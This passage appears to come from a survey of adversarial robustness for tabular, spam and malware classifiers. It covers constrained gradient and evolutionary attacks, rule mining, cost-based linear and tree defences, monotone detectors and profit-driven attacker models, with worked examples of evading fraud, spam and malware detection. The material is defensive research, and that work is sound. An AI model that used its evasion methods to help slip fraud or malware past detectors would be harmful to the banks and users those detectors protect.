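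On plausibility, they argue that many attackers need to fool only a detector, not a human analyst. They cite Gilmer and colleagues, who searched for a real case in which an attacker's changes had to be imperceptible and found none. They add that the claims about plausibility in the Android work are untested. Pierazzi and colleagues treat some ways of adding code as plausible by design and obfuscation as suspicious, but no study has examined whether analysts can tell the difference.

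Scano and colleagues seem right that neither condition belongs in every definition of a feasible change, though they have an interest in saying so because their own attack enforces neither. Dropping a condition makes the feasible set larger, and a model that withstands every change in the larger set also withstands every change in the smaller one.

But some systems include people or filters that an attack must get past. A phishing page has to convince its victim. Simonetto and colleagues point to work with a major bank on credit scoring, where staff who check applications by hand could stop an attack that the model misses. In such cases, the need to look plausible limits what an attacker can change, and an evaluation that ignores this limit would underestimate the system's robustness.

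Pierazzi and colleagues also justify the preprocessing condition without relying on what current products do. Features that a simple filter can erase tend to be the first that developers remove when they improve a model, so an attack that relies on them may not last. That is a good reason to report whether an attack survives cleaning, but not to call it infeasible when nobody does the cleaning.

### Must the true label stay the same?

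Robust error is measured by comparing the model's prediction for x' with the original label y, which is fair only if y is still correct for x'. Image researchers ensure this by restricting x' to a small norm ball around x.

Tabular data comes as rows of named features. According to *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), Kireev and colleagues distinguish the financial cost of an attack on such data from the imperceptibility that image researchers want.

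Card fraud is the clearest case for this view. A payment is fraudulent because the person making it has no right to use the card or account. A new email domain or billing country doesn't change that, however far the features move. The label therefore stays correct without a distance limit, and adding one would only leave out attacks that a fraudster could afford.

Loans are less clear, because two applicants may change their features by the same amount even if only one becomes a safer borrower. Someone who asks for $9,000 instead of $10,000 will have less to repay, so the lender may be right to approve the smaller loan, and counting that approval as an error would exaggerate the model's weakness. But it is a mistake to approve someone who borrows a relative's car for a week to improve an application, because this doesn't make them a safer borrower.

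A more accurate definition would compare the model's answer with the label that x' deserves:

$$\max_{x'\in F(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y(x')\}.$$

But y(x') is usually unknown. A lender knows which past borrowers repaid, but not whether they would have repaid a smaller loan.

Security researchers often ask instead whether the altered input still serves the attacker's purpose. When they can rebuild the real object, they can run it to check. Sheatsley and colleagues had only feature vectors, so they required each feature of an altered attack to stay within the range recorded for that class of attack. In their example, traffic that floods a server has a normalised packet rate between about 0.75 and 1, so the attacker may not lower it below 0.75. This is a rough substitute for running the attack, because each feature can be within its range while the combination does no damage, and a slower flood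 than any in the data might still work.

No single rule for which changes to allow suits every application. An image's label depends on its content, so researchers have to explicitly rule out changes that would alter the label. They don't have to do this for fraud, where the label depends on who is acting. Credit scoring requires a case-by-case judgement about which changes make a borrower safer, and a distance limit is no substitute for that judgement.

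### Keeping an attack feasible

To measure robustness, a defender has to search the feasible set F(x) for a change that fools the model. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual gradient attack within a norm ball, doesn't account for constraints involving instalments or protocols.

One remedy is to include the constraints in the quantity that the attack maximises. Simonetto and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this kind, called CPGD, which maximises

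$$L(x)=\text{loss}(x,y)-\sum_i \text{penalty}(x,\omega_i).$$

Each rule ωᵢ has a penalty that is zero when x obeys it and grows as x moves away from obeying it. Their example comes from credit scoring. The term must be 36 or 60 months, and an applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts. The penalty is

$$\min(|\text{term}-36|,\,|\text{term}-60|)+\max(0,\,\text{open}-\text{total}).$$

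An application with a term of 47 months, 12 open accounts and 10 total accounts has a penalty of 11 + 2 = 13. When two rules are joined by "or", the penalty is the smaller of their two penalties, because satisfying either rule is enough. When they are joined by "and", the penalties are added.

Penalties draw the attack towards the feasible set but rarely land it exactly on an equation. The improved version, CAPGD, therefore repairs the input at every step:

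$$x_{k+1}=\text{repair}\big(\text{clip}(x_k+s_k\nabla L(x_k))\big).$$

Clipping brings the input back within the permitted distance of the original. The repair then sets the feature in each equation of the form "feature = expression" to the value of the expression. In the loan example, it would recalculate the instalment. The repair doesn't guarantee that all the other relationships still hold, so the output needs a final check. CAPGD also adds momentum, halves its step size sₖ when progress stalls and makes two attempts, one starting from the original input and the other from a random point nearby.

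These adjustments made a large difference in the 2024 experiments. On the credit data, a neural network called RLN rejected 68.3% of the loans it should have rejected. CPGD didn't change that figure, and CAPGD reduced it to 0.2%.

Gradient attacks still have trouble when the feasible set is split into separate pieces. Sheatsley and colleagues tried enforcing the rules at every step and found that the feasible inputs sometimes formed "archipelagos", with each input confined to a small island. An evolutionary search can jump between islands. It repeatedly changes and recombines a population of altered inputs at random, keeping those that best fool the model, obey the rules and stay close to the original. It needs no gradient, so it also works on decision trees, but it is slow.

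The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) tries CAPGD on every input, then runs an evolutionary search called MOEVA only on the inputs where CAPGD fails. CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA alone, and it was the most effective attack, or tied for most effective, in 19 of 20 combinations of dataset and model.

### Rules mined from data

These attacks need a list of rules. Experts can write one, but a large dataset may follow rules that nobody has written down. Sheatsley and colleagues learned their rules from data with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant, which starts with every candidate rule and deletes any that a real record breaks.

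Suppose the data contains TCP connections to the services SSH and DNS, and UDP connections to DNS and NTP. The candidate rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is NTP" fails because one record combines UDP with DNS. The candidate rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is DNS or NTP" holds for every record, and it correctly rules out SSH over UDP. On a network dataset with 11 features, the algorithm kept 5,330 rules.

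A single corrupt record can delete a good rule this way. CaFA, a system built by Ben-Tov and colleagues, is more tolerant because it accepts a rule even if up to 1% of the training records violate it. It mines rules called denial constraints, which list statements that can't all be true of the same pair of records. For loans, such a rule might say that two applications with the same amount, rate and term can't have different instalments. This captures part of the instalment formula without anyone knowing it, but it detects a false instalment only if the training data contains a matching application.

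CaFA runs a gradient attack suited to mixed data, rounding integer features to whole numbers and choosing valid categories as it goes. A constraint solver then looks for the smallest set of features to change so that the result obeys the mined rules.

A mined set of rules can be wrong in two ways, and researchers borrow terms from logic for them. The rules are complete if every real input passes, and sound if everything that passes is real. Neither is directly measurable, since nobody has a list of all real inputs. Ben-Tov and colleagues estimate them as follows:

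- For completeness, they take real records that played no part in the mining and calculate the share that pass.
- For soundness, they write down some rules that they know to be true. They take records that pass the mined rules, break one known rule in each by inserting a random forbidden value, and calculate the share that the mined rules now reject.

Either score is easy to maximise alone, because an empty list of rules is perfectly complete and a list that rejects everything is perfectly sound. An F1 score therefore combines the two as 2cs/(c + s), where c is completeness and s is soundness. By this measure, denial constraints did better than the form of Valiant's rules that is practical to compute.

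For a defender, though, incomplete rules are the more serious error, because they leave out changes the attacker can make and so make the model look safer than it is. Unsound rules make it look weaker than it is by including changes the attacker can't make.

The available estimates of completeness are only partly reassuring. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from training data alone, the rules rejected just 1.7% of network test records and 0.45% of phishing test records. But those records were ordinary, and an attacker looks for unusual inputs, which rules learned from ordinary data are most likely to reject by mistake. The soundness estimate is also limited, because it tests only for violations of rules that somebody already knew.

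### Do constraints protect a model?

For a fixed model, constraining the attacker can never increase robust error. If the attacker has to choose from F(x) instead of the whole norm ball around x, the worst available change cannot become more harmful. How much protection this gives is an open question.

In 2021 Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that restricting an attacker to feasible changes makes a model much more robust. They attacked two neural networks, one that detects network intrusions and one that detects phishing pages, and found that up to 82% of the inputs produced by projected gradient descent (PGD) broke the rules mined from the data. They then used a solver to move these inputs back to feasible values, altering at most a fifth of the features. On the phishing data, this restored 34% of the model's accuracy.

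Three years later, CAA attacked TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, on a botnet-detection dataset while obeying all 360 rules linking the features. TabNet caught 96.1% of the botnet traffic before the attack and none afterwards, the largest drop in accuracy that CAA caused.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The 82% measures how often PGD, which ignores the rules, leaves the feasible set, whereas robust error depends on whether the set contains even one successful change. The 34% comes from attacking first and repairing later, which can undo the attack, as it did for the loan application. The scoring also made the model look more robust, because the solver failed to repair about 40% of PGD's outputs on the phishing data and each failure counted as a correct classification.

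Results in the 2021 paper suggest that the attack was the problem. Sheatsley and colleagues also built an attack that changes one feature at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its outputs broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% of PGD's, and the solver could repair almost all of them.

Some of the same researchers had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) reported misclassification rates above 95% on network data for attacks that obeyed the rules the researchers had extracted. An attacker who controlled just five randomly chosen features still succeeded about half the time.

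More recent evidence also favours the attacker. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran their own gradient attack with Valiant's rules, the kind used in 2021. It produced inputs that obeyed the rules and fooled the model 87.6% of the time, compared with at most 60.0% in the earlier work.

The botnet results show that a weak attack can easily make constraints seem more protective than they are. CAPGD, which takes the constraints into account, had no effect on any of the five models. An evaluation using only CAPGD would have put TabNet's robust accuracy at 96.1%, when it was actually zero. Two other models, RLN and VIME, kept robust accuracies of 94.0% and 40.8% under CAA's normal settings, but both fell to zero when Simonetto and colleagues ran the evolutionary search for 1,000 rounds.

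The remaining two models, TabTransformer and STG, stayed at 95.3% even then. All five models had the same data and rules, so the rules alone can't explain the difference. An unsuccessful search doesn't show whether these two models have no feasible weakness within the permitted distance or have one that nobody has found.

Adversarial training helps more reliably than constraints do, but not for every model. After adversarial training with PGD, TabTransformer's robust accuracy on the credit data rose from 7.9% to 70.3%. VIME's rose only from 2.4% to 10.4%, and TabNet no longer rejected any bad loans, with or without an attack. These figures cover only loans that the model should reject, so a model that rejected every applicant would score 100%. Judging the models therefore also requires their accuracy on good loans.

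Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy later used CAA as the standard attack in *TabularBench* (2024), a public benchmark of more than 200 tabular deep-learning models in finance, healthcare and security. The benchmark lets researchers compare defences under the same rules, as a shared ε does for images.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) extended the question to TabPFN and TabICL. These models are pretrained on many tables and classify a new row by reading it alongside labelled examples, with no further training. Small, structured changes to the new row substantially reduced their accuracy, even when the labelled examples were unchanged. Attacks built on these models also worked against random forests and other conventional models. As a defence, the researchers gradually replaced the labelled examples with attacked versions, which improved robustness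 without changing the model's weights.

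## Building the constraint into linear models, decision trees and monotone models

With most models, a defender has to search for the worst change an attacker is allowed to make, but some simpler models don't require this search. For a linear model, a short formula gives the most an attacker can change the output. A decision tree's training algorithm can account for the attacker's limits each time it chooses a split. If attackers can add things but not remove them, a monotone model, whose score never falls when something is added, makes additions useless for evading detection.

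### How far an attacker can lower a linear score

A linear classifier gives an input x the score

$$g(x)=w\cdot x+b.$$

It flags x as malicious if g(x) is zero or more, so an attacker has to bring the score below zero.

Suppose that changing feature i by one unit costs pᵢ in either direction, and that the attacker has a total budget of B. If δᵢ is the change to feature i, the score falls by at most

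$$\sum_i|w_i||\delta_i|=\sum_i\frac{|w_i|}{p_i}\,p_i|\delta_i|\;\le\;B\max_i\frac{|w_i|}{p_i}.$$

Here pᵢ|δᵢ| is the money spent on feature i, and |wᵢ|/pᵢ is how much each dollar spent on that feature lowers the score. The attacker does best by spending the whole budget on the feature with the highest |wᵢ|/pᵢ, which lowers the score by exactly the amount on the right-hand side.

If each feature has its own limit rᵢ instead, the attacker doesn't have to choose between features. Moving every feature to its limit lowers the score by

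$$\sum_i|w_i|\,r_i.$$

In this example, a classifier has two features with weights (3, 1) and prices p = (6, 1), and the attacker has a budget of B = 2. The separate limits in the second row are B/pᵢ, the furthest the attacker could move each feature by spending the whole budget on it.

| Assumed limit | Largest fall in the score | Apparent weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget of 2, prices (6, 1) | 2 × max(3/6, 1/1) = 2 | Second feature |
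| Separate limits (1/3, 2) | 3 × 1/3 + 1 × 2 = 3 | Second feature |
| Total budget of 2, prices ignored | 2 × max(3, 1) = 6 | First feature |

If a malicious input scores 2.5, this attacker can't evade the classifier, but the last two rows suggest that it can. Separate limits overestimate the attacker because they give each feature the full budget. With 100 features that all offer the same fall in score per dollar, the estimated fall would be 100 times too large.

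Ignoring the prices is worse, because it leads the defender to treat the wrong feature as the weak point. If the defender responds by evening out the weights to (2, 2), the figure that ignores prices improves from 6 to 4, but the true figure doubles from 2 to 4. This happens because the new classifier relies more on the second feature, which costs a sixth as much to change as the first.

Prices can also differ by direction. To lower the score, an attacker reduces a feature with a positive weight and raises one with a negative weight. With pᵢ⁻ as the price of lowering feature i and pᵢ⁺ as the price of raising it, the largest fall is

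$$B\max_i\;\max\!\Big(\frac{w_i}{p_i^-},\,\frac{-w_i}{p_i^+}\Big).$$

### From a limit to a training penalty

Let Δ(w) be the largest fall in the score under whichever limit applies. Linear classifiers often train on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y g(x)), where y is 1 for malicious examples and −1 for legitimate ones. The loss is zero only if the score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1. The worst attack on a malicious example raises its loss to

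$$\max\big(0,\;1-g(x)+\Delta(w)\big).$$

Minimising this loss performs adversarial training exactly, without an inner search. The problem is still convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, connected the attacker's limit to something that most programmers already use. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights, which discourages it from fitting accidents in the training data. They showed that such a penalty is equivalent to training against an attacker with a budget c for the whole training set:

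$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_i\max\big(0,1-y_i\,g(x_i-\delta_i)\big)=c\,\|w\|_*+\sum_i\max\big(0,1-y_i\,g(x_i)\big).$$

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of a change, and its dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest drop in the score that a change of size 1 can cause.

The proof first shows that the attacker can add at most c‖w‖\* to the loss in total, because moving a score one unit in the wrong direction adds at most one unit. It then shows that the attacker can add exactly this amount by using the whole budget on an example the classifier already gets wrong. The theorem assumes that no linear classifier gets every training example right, so such an example always exists.

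Each kind of limit leads to a different penalty:

| Limit on the attacker | Penalty | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget with prices pᵢ | c · max \|wᵢ\|/pᵢ | Tends to make them proportional to the prices |
| Separate limits proportional to rᵢ | c · Σ rᵢ\|wᵢ\| | Sets many to zero, especially where rᵢ is large |
| Straight-line (l2) distance | c · √(Σ wᵢ²) | Shrinks them all, as in a standard SVM |

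The first penalty depends only on the highest ratio of a feature's weight to the share of the attacker's budget used by each unit of change, so any other weight can grow without adding to the penalty until it reaches the same ratio. The second grows with every weight, which favours a model with few features. A defender facing a total budget should therefore spread the weight over many features, while one facing separate limits should concentrate it on a few. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) found in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* that sparse data, in which most values are zero, also helps. Under l∞ limits on each pixel, they protected a linear classifier with a processing step that made images of handwritten digits sparse.

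The theorem doesn't fit a real attacker exactly. Xu and colleagues share one budget across all training examples because they consider it too pessimistic to assume that every example suffers the worst disturbance at once. Sharing a budget makes sense for random noise, but a spammer can disguise every message. The theorem also requires symmetric limits, which rules out an attacker who can add features but not remove them. Putting Δ(w) inside the loss for each malicious example avoids both problems.

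### Tests on spam and malware

*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) compared penalties for training linear classifiers to detect spam and PDF malware. The spam filter recorded whether each of 200 words appeared, and the attacker could add or remove a limited number of them. The PDF detector counted 114 keywords, which the attacker could only add, because removing one could break the file.

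In both tests, the SVM with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker made more changes. The theory predicts this for a limit on the total change. But this SVM gives almost every feature some weight, which makes it slow on small devices. A mixture of the first two penalties in the table, with equal prices and limits, gave reasonable security with far fewer features.

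The PDF test also shows why the direction of an attacker's changes matters. The researchers measured how evenly each model spread its weights, expecting more even weights to mean better security. The mixed-penalty model was harder to evade than the standard SVM, even though its weights were less even. They explain that the measure allows for both adding and removing keywords, while this attacker could only add them.

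Several of the same researchers ran a larger test on Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware, using 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones (*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017). Drebin's features record whether an app contains particular items, such as permissions and function calls. Each feature can change only once, so an attacker who makes K changes lowers the score by at most the sum of the K largest weights. To limit that sum, the researchers set upper and lower bounds on every weight.

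Each detector was set to flag 1% of harmless apps by mistake, and the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The original detector's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes to each malicious app, while the bounded version's fell to 60% after fifteen. That is about seven times as many changes, although the paper reports about ten times. Without an attack, the bounded version caught only slightly less malware than the original.

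Attackers had mostly added harmless-looking features to fool the original detector, but removing suspicious features worked better against the bounded one. Removal is harder because a mistake can stop the app from working.

Neither study treated some features as harder for the attacker to change than others. Demontis and colleagues note that different groups of features may need different bounds on their weights, but in the Android test they used the same upper and lower bounds for all 10,000 features. The results support spreading weight across features when the attacker can make only a limited number of changes, but neither study tested whether a feature's weight should depend on how hard it is to change.

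### Growing a tree under attack

A decision tree is built one split at a time. At each node, the algorithm tries many splits, each comparing one feature with a threshold, and keeps the one that best separates the classes. A common measure of separation is Gini impurity, the chance that two examples drawn at random from a group (with replacement) belong to different classes. The gain of a split is the impurity before it minus the weighted average impurity of the two groups after it.

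Chen and colleagues calculate the gain after an attack:

1. As in the box constraint, an expert's cost ratings set how far an attacker can raise feature j (hⱼ) or lower it (lⱼ).
2. For a threshold η, the algorithm collects the examples between η − hⱼ and η + lⱼ. These form the uncertain set, because an attacker can move any of them across the threshold.
3. Examples outside this range stay on their own side. The algorithm then takes the uncertain examples one at a time and puts each on the side that gives the higher impurity.
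4. It calculates the gain from the resulting groups and keeps the split with the highest gain.

Suppose six messages have the values 1, 2, 3, 8, 8.8 and 11 on some feature, and only the last two are spam. An attacker can raise the feature by 0.5 or lower it by 2. (The values are invented, but the situation follows an example in the paper.)

| Threshold | Ordinary gain | Uncertain messages | Gain under attack | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack |
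|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 | 0.44 | 8 and 8.8 | 0.03 | 100% | 67% |
| 5.5 | 0.22 | None | 0.22 | 83% | 83% |

Ordinary training chooses 8.4, which separates the messages perfectly. To score this threshold for robust training, the greedy rule starts with the legitimate message at 8. Leaving it on the left would keep both groups pure, so the rule moves it to the right. It then moves the spam at 8.8 to the left. These moves remove almost all of the gain from splitting at 8.4, so robust training chooses 5.5. This threshold always misclassifies the message at 8, but no attacker can move any message across it.

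The greedy rule saves time by not checking all 2ⁿ ways to arrange n uncertain examples on the two sides of a split, but it doesn't always find the most damaging one. Chen and colleagues compared it with the shortcut in an earlier method for training robust trees under l∞ limits. On four benchmark datasets, the greedy rule found a more damaging arrangement than the shortcut in 88% to nearly 100% of the splits, but a less damaging one in up to 9%.

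If the assumed limits are wrong, the uncertainty set is wrong too. For this reason, the boundary designed for a square set in a four-point example has a robust accuracy of 50% instead of the expected 75%.

The box constraint still sets no overall budget, and Chen and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Nineteen spam detectors

Chen and colleagues tested the method on spam links posted on Twitter, using about 186,500 malicious tweets and 236,100 harmless ones. Most of the 25 features describe the servers and redirects behind a link. Three features are expensive for a spammer to change in one direction. For example, a spammer who wants fewer domains per server at the final page has to rent more servers that tolerate criminal content.

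The researchers trained 19 models in four families. The first family uses all four cost levels, and each of the others merges two of them. Within a family, the models differ in the width of the intervals. They then used the exact attack on tree ensembles by Kantchelian and colleagues to find the lowest-cost successful change.

The table shows the first family alongside three models from the earlier l∞ method. Features range from 0 to 1. Moving a feature across its whole range costs 1 in a negligible-cost direction, 2 in a low-cost direction and 4 in a medium-cost direction. High-cost changes are impossible.

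| Model | Widest allowed change | Accuracy | False positives | Spam caught at 1% false positives | Average evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 99.4% | 0.9% | 99.7% | 0.010 |
| M1 | 8% | 98.2% | 2.1% | 96.1% | 0.099 |
| M2 | 12% | 96.5% | 4.1% | 79.5% | 0.106 |
| M3 | 20% | 97.0% | 4.1% | 82.1% | 0.064 |
| M4 | 28% | 94.4% | 4.3% | 75.4% | 0.043 |
| M5 | 32% | 93.9% | 9.6% | 69.1% | 0.034 |
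| l∞ | 3% | 96.6% | 5.5% | 81.8% | 0.080 |
| l∞ | 5% | 94.5% | 7.3% | 79.1% | 0.133 |
| l∞ | 10% | 91.9% | 12.0% | 69.3% | 0.156 |

The paper's main result is that M2 costs 10.6 times as much to evade as the ordinary model. The best models in the other families cost 6.4 to 10 times as much. M1 still looks like the better choice, because it costs 9.9 times as much to evade and catches 96% of spam at a 1% false positive rate, while M2 catches less than 80%.

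Widening the intervals beyond M2 reduced the evasion cost, even though the training assumed a stronger attacker. The evasion cost also fell in the second family as the intervals widened, but it rose in the fourth and moved irregularly in the third. Chen and colleagues conclude that the widths need tuning, but they don't explain the pattern. A plausible reason is that very wide intervals put so many examples in the uncertain set that hardly any split shows a gain, so the algorithm has little basis for choosing between splits.

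The case for using costs instead of a norm is also more limited than the paper suggests. Chen and colleagues say their method gives stronger robustness, higher accuracy and fewer false positives than the l∞ method, but their best models beat only the narrowest l∞ model on all three. The two wider l∞ models cost more to evade than any of the 19 cost-based models under all four ways of assigning costs to the changes. They achieve this by flagging 7% and 12% of harmless tweets, so the cost-based models are better for a defender who can't accept that many false alarms.

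The larger size of the robust models may also explain part of the tenfold increase. Each had 150 trees with a maximum depth of 24, while the ordinary model had 30 trees with a maximum depth of 8.

Another experiment in the paper shows that the size of the change needed to evade a model can be misleading on its own. On a dataset where 90% of the test examples belonged to one class, an attacker had to make changes nearly four times as large to evade a robust forest as to evade an ordinary one. But the robust forest's accuracy was only 92%, because it rarely predicted the other class.

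### Detectors that additions can't fool

Budgets are hard to justify for some malware. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that victims don't inspect the contents of a program file, so an attacker can pad it heavily without making the malware less useful. The attacker is limited instead by the kinds of change available. Software can add sections to a file automatically, but removing an imported function requires the source code, which criminals who buy their malware may not have.

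A monotone classifier takes advantage of this. Its score f never falls when a feature rises:

$$x\le x'\;\Rightarrow\;f(x)\le f(x'),$$

where x ≤ x' means that no feature is lower in x' than in x. Suppose the classifier flags every input whose score is at least τ. If the attacker can only raise features, every altered version x' of a flagged input x satisfies

$$f(x')\ge f(x)\ge\tau,$$

so the classifier flags x' too. The proof doesn't use a budget, so it holds for any number of additions.

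For linear models, this is an extreme case of the formula with separate limits on raising and lowering features. If the attacker can raise features without limit, a single negative weight lets them lower the score without limit. If they also can't lower features, they can't reduce the score of a model with no negative weights. A monotone linear detector has no negative weights, so it can't count any feature as evidence that a program is harmless.

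This restriction reduces accuracy. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues proposed monotone malware detectors in 2018, and Gimenez and colleagues describe the loss in detection as significant. In their own tests, they chose 40 features of Windows programs that are difficult to reduce automatically, such as the number of sections and imported functions, and compared them with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. All the test malware came from families absent from the training data.

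The table gives each model's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random malicious program above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. The "not evaded" columns show the share of 200 correctly detected malware samples for which all eight attacks failed, with each attack limited to 60 seconds.

| Model | AUC, 40 features | Not evaded, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Not evaded, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
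| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |

On the 40 features, making the boosted trees monotone reduced the AUC by 16 points and stopped only two more of the 200 samples from evading detection. Most of the protection came from the choice of features. However, the monotone models have a proof that covers any number of additions, while the ordinary models were tested only against eight time-limited attacks. Gimenez and colleagues prefer an ordinary random forest on the 40 features, which had an AUC of 94.6% and which 98.5% of samples failed to evade.

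On EMBER, the monotone models were slightly easier to evade than the ordinary ones. The proof requires features that an attacker can't lower by adding to the real program, but many of EMBER's features are proportions, such as how often each byte value occurs in a file's readable text. Adding text full of other bytes lowers that proportion.

### Ordering programs by what attackers can do

Gimenez and colleagues also extend the idea beyond additions. Let M be the set of transformations available to the attacker, and write P ≤ P' if some sequence of them turns program P into program P'. A detector is robust if it flags P' whenever it flags P and P ≤ P'. With φ as the function that computes the features, it is enough for both φ and f to be monotone:

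$$P\le P'\;\Rightarrow\;\varphi(P)\le\varphi(P')\;\Rightarrow\;f(\varphi(P))\le f(\varphi(P')).$$

If two programs are each reachable from the other, a robust detector has to give them the same answer. If neither is reachable from the other, the condition doesn't restrict how the detector treats the pair.

They also prove a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one working on suitably transformed features. Their proof assumes that the attacker can't lower the score at all, although their definition of robustness only protects the decision. The result still holds for the decision, because the detector's own yes-or-no answer can serve as the single transformed feature, and no change available to the attacker turns a yes into a no. But the result is of limited use, because it shows that suitable features exist without showing how to find them unless you already have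 a robust detector.

ERDALT, the system that Gimenez and colleagues built on this idea, tries to learn suitable features from examples of attacks. In their example, an attacker replaces calls to CreateFile with calls to an equivalent function, CreateFileEx. Each replacement lowers the CreateFile count by 1 and raises the CreateFileEx count by 1, so the CreateFile count isn't monotone, but the sum of the two counts doesn't change.

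A first layer learns such combinations. If δ is the change in the features caused by one transformation, the layer L has to satisfy L(δ) ≥ 0 for each δ in the examples. It is linear, so a sequence of these transformations gives

$$L\Big(\sum_k\delta_k\Big)=\sum_k L(\delta_k)\ge 0.$$

No output of the layer can fall, so the monotone network that reads those outputs can't lower its score. The guarantee depends on knowing every possible δ, but the researchers had only 1,033 attack examples. On EMBER, ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0%, and attacks failed on 96.0% of samples. Without the first layer, a monotone network reached an AUC of 87.4%, and attacks failed on 71.5% of samples.

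### Deleting the cheap features

The simplest defence is to delete every feature that attackers can change easily. Gimenez and colleagues tried a version that removes every EMBER feature whose value fell during any of the example attacks. Boosted trees trained on the remaining features had an AUC of 93.8%, down from 97.5%, and none of the 200 samples evaded them. This was slightly better than ERDALT on both measures.

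Results were less encouraging in the Android study, where Demontis and colleagues trained a version of their bounded detector using only the app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. Attackers can add entries to the manifest but can't easily remove them. This version caught significantly less malware when there was no attack, and it usually did worse than the full bounded detector on apps disguised with a commercial tool, even though the tool mainly altered the code and left the manifest almost intact.

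Deleting features can also make a detector easier to evade, because the remaining features need larger weights. Suppose a detector has ten features, each with a weight of 0.3, and an attacker can change them by at most one unit in total. The attacker can then lower the score by 0.3. If the defender deletes eight features, and retraining raises the other two weights to 1.5 to keep the scores of malicious inputs the same, the attacker can lower the score by 1.5. If the attacker could instead change every feature by one unit, the score would fall by 3 both before and after the deletion, so the deletion would do no harm.

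A different problem arises when an attacker can replace one feature with another, as Li and Vorobeychik pointed out in 2014. Suppose a spam filter gives a weight of 1 to both "free" and "complimentary". Replacing "free" with "complimentary" doesn't change a message's score. But if the defender drops "complimentary" from the filter's features because it rarely appears in spam, that replacement lowers the score by 1.

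A list that scores the attacker's loss from changing each word separately wouldn't reveal this weakness. Removing "free" would score as a large loss because the offer is the point of the message, but replacing it with a synonym keeps the offer and loses almost nothing. The defender would therefore overestimate how much an attacker must give up to evade the filter.

The deletion rule in the malware study has the same weakness. If the example attacks only replace CreateFile with CreateFileEx, the rule deletes the first count and keeps the second. An attacker can then lower the remaining count by making the opposite replacement. The perfect test score is little evidence about this risk, because the example attacks and the test attacks apparently came from the same software package. Adding the two counts would protect against replacement in either direction, but only if the defender keeps both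 counts.

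## Attackers who weigh gain against cost

Suppose a fraudster will spend up to $30 on any attack, regardless of what it earns. This fraudster would pay $20.50 to disguise a $10 payment, losing $10.50, but would refuse to pay $34.50 to disguise a $267 payment, which would gain $232.50. Someone who commits fraud for money would do the opposite, so a defender modeling that attacker needs to know what an attack earns as well as what it costs.

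### A budget for each input

Kireev and colleagues call the money that a successful attack brings in its gain, g. The profit is the gain minus the manipulation cost:

$$u(x')=g(x')-c(x,x').$$

The attacker goes ahead only if the altered input evades the classifier and the profit reaches a wanted margin τ. With τ = 0, the attacker is content to break even. If altering the input doesn't alter the gain, so that g(x') = g(x), the condition on profit becomes a condition on cost:

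$$g(x)-c(x,x')\ge\tau\iff c(x,x')\le g(x)-\tau=\varepsilon(x).$$

The attacker again has a budget, but now a separate one for each input. In the card example, the attacker gains the $267 payment and spends $34.50 to change the card type, email domain and billing country, for a profit of $232.50. The table compares that payment with two smaller ones, with the same prices for the changes.

| Payment | Profit after changing card and email ($20.50) | Profit after all three changes ($34.50) | Budget if τ = $0 | Budget if τ = $50 |
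|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$10.50 | −$24.50 | $10 | None |
| $28 | $7.50 | −$6.50 | $28 | None |
| $267 | $246.50 | $232.50 | $267 | $217 |

A fraudster who wants at least $50 from each attack ignores the two smaller payments, however cheap the disguise. A larger margin therefore weakens the attacker, unlike a larger fixed budget, which strengthens it.

The attacker has an attack worth making exactly when g(x) − c*(x) is at least τ, where c*(x) is the lowest cost of a successful change.

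Some changes do affect the gain. A fraudster could avoid suspicion by charging $28 instead of $267, which costs nothing to do but gives up $239. The condition for attacking can be rewritten to cover this case:

$$c(x,x')+\big[g(x)-g(x')\big]\le g(x)-\tau.$$

The lost gain counts as another cost. Kireev and colleagues suggest treating the risk of getting caught similarly, by subtracting the expected loss from the gain. If the bank reversed a fifth of the payments that got past its model (an invented figure), the expected gain from the $267 payment would be $213.60, and the profit after all three changes would be $179.10.

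A profit-seeking attacker may also have a fixed budget. Kireev and colleagues describe one who looks for the most profitable attack within that budget. In preliminary experiments, the results hardly differed from those for a budget limit alone.

### Strategic classification

Economists and computer scientists have studied a closely related decision by people who are not criminals. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used this to choose pupils, parents would soon buy many books without reading them.

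They model the situation as a game in two moves. The defender first publishes a classifier f, which answers +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Each person then sees the classifier and may change their input from x to x', choosing the x' that maximises

$$f(x')-c(x,x').$$

Moving from rejection to acceptance raises the first term from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. A rejected person therefore moves if some accepted input costs less than 2 to reach, and otherwise stays put. Anyone the classifier already accepts has no reason to move. The gain is the same for everyone, so everyone has the same budget of 2.

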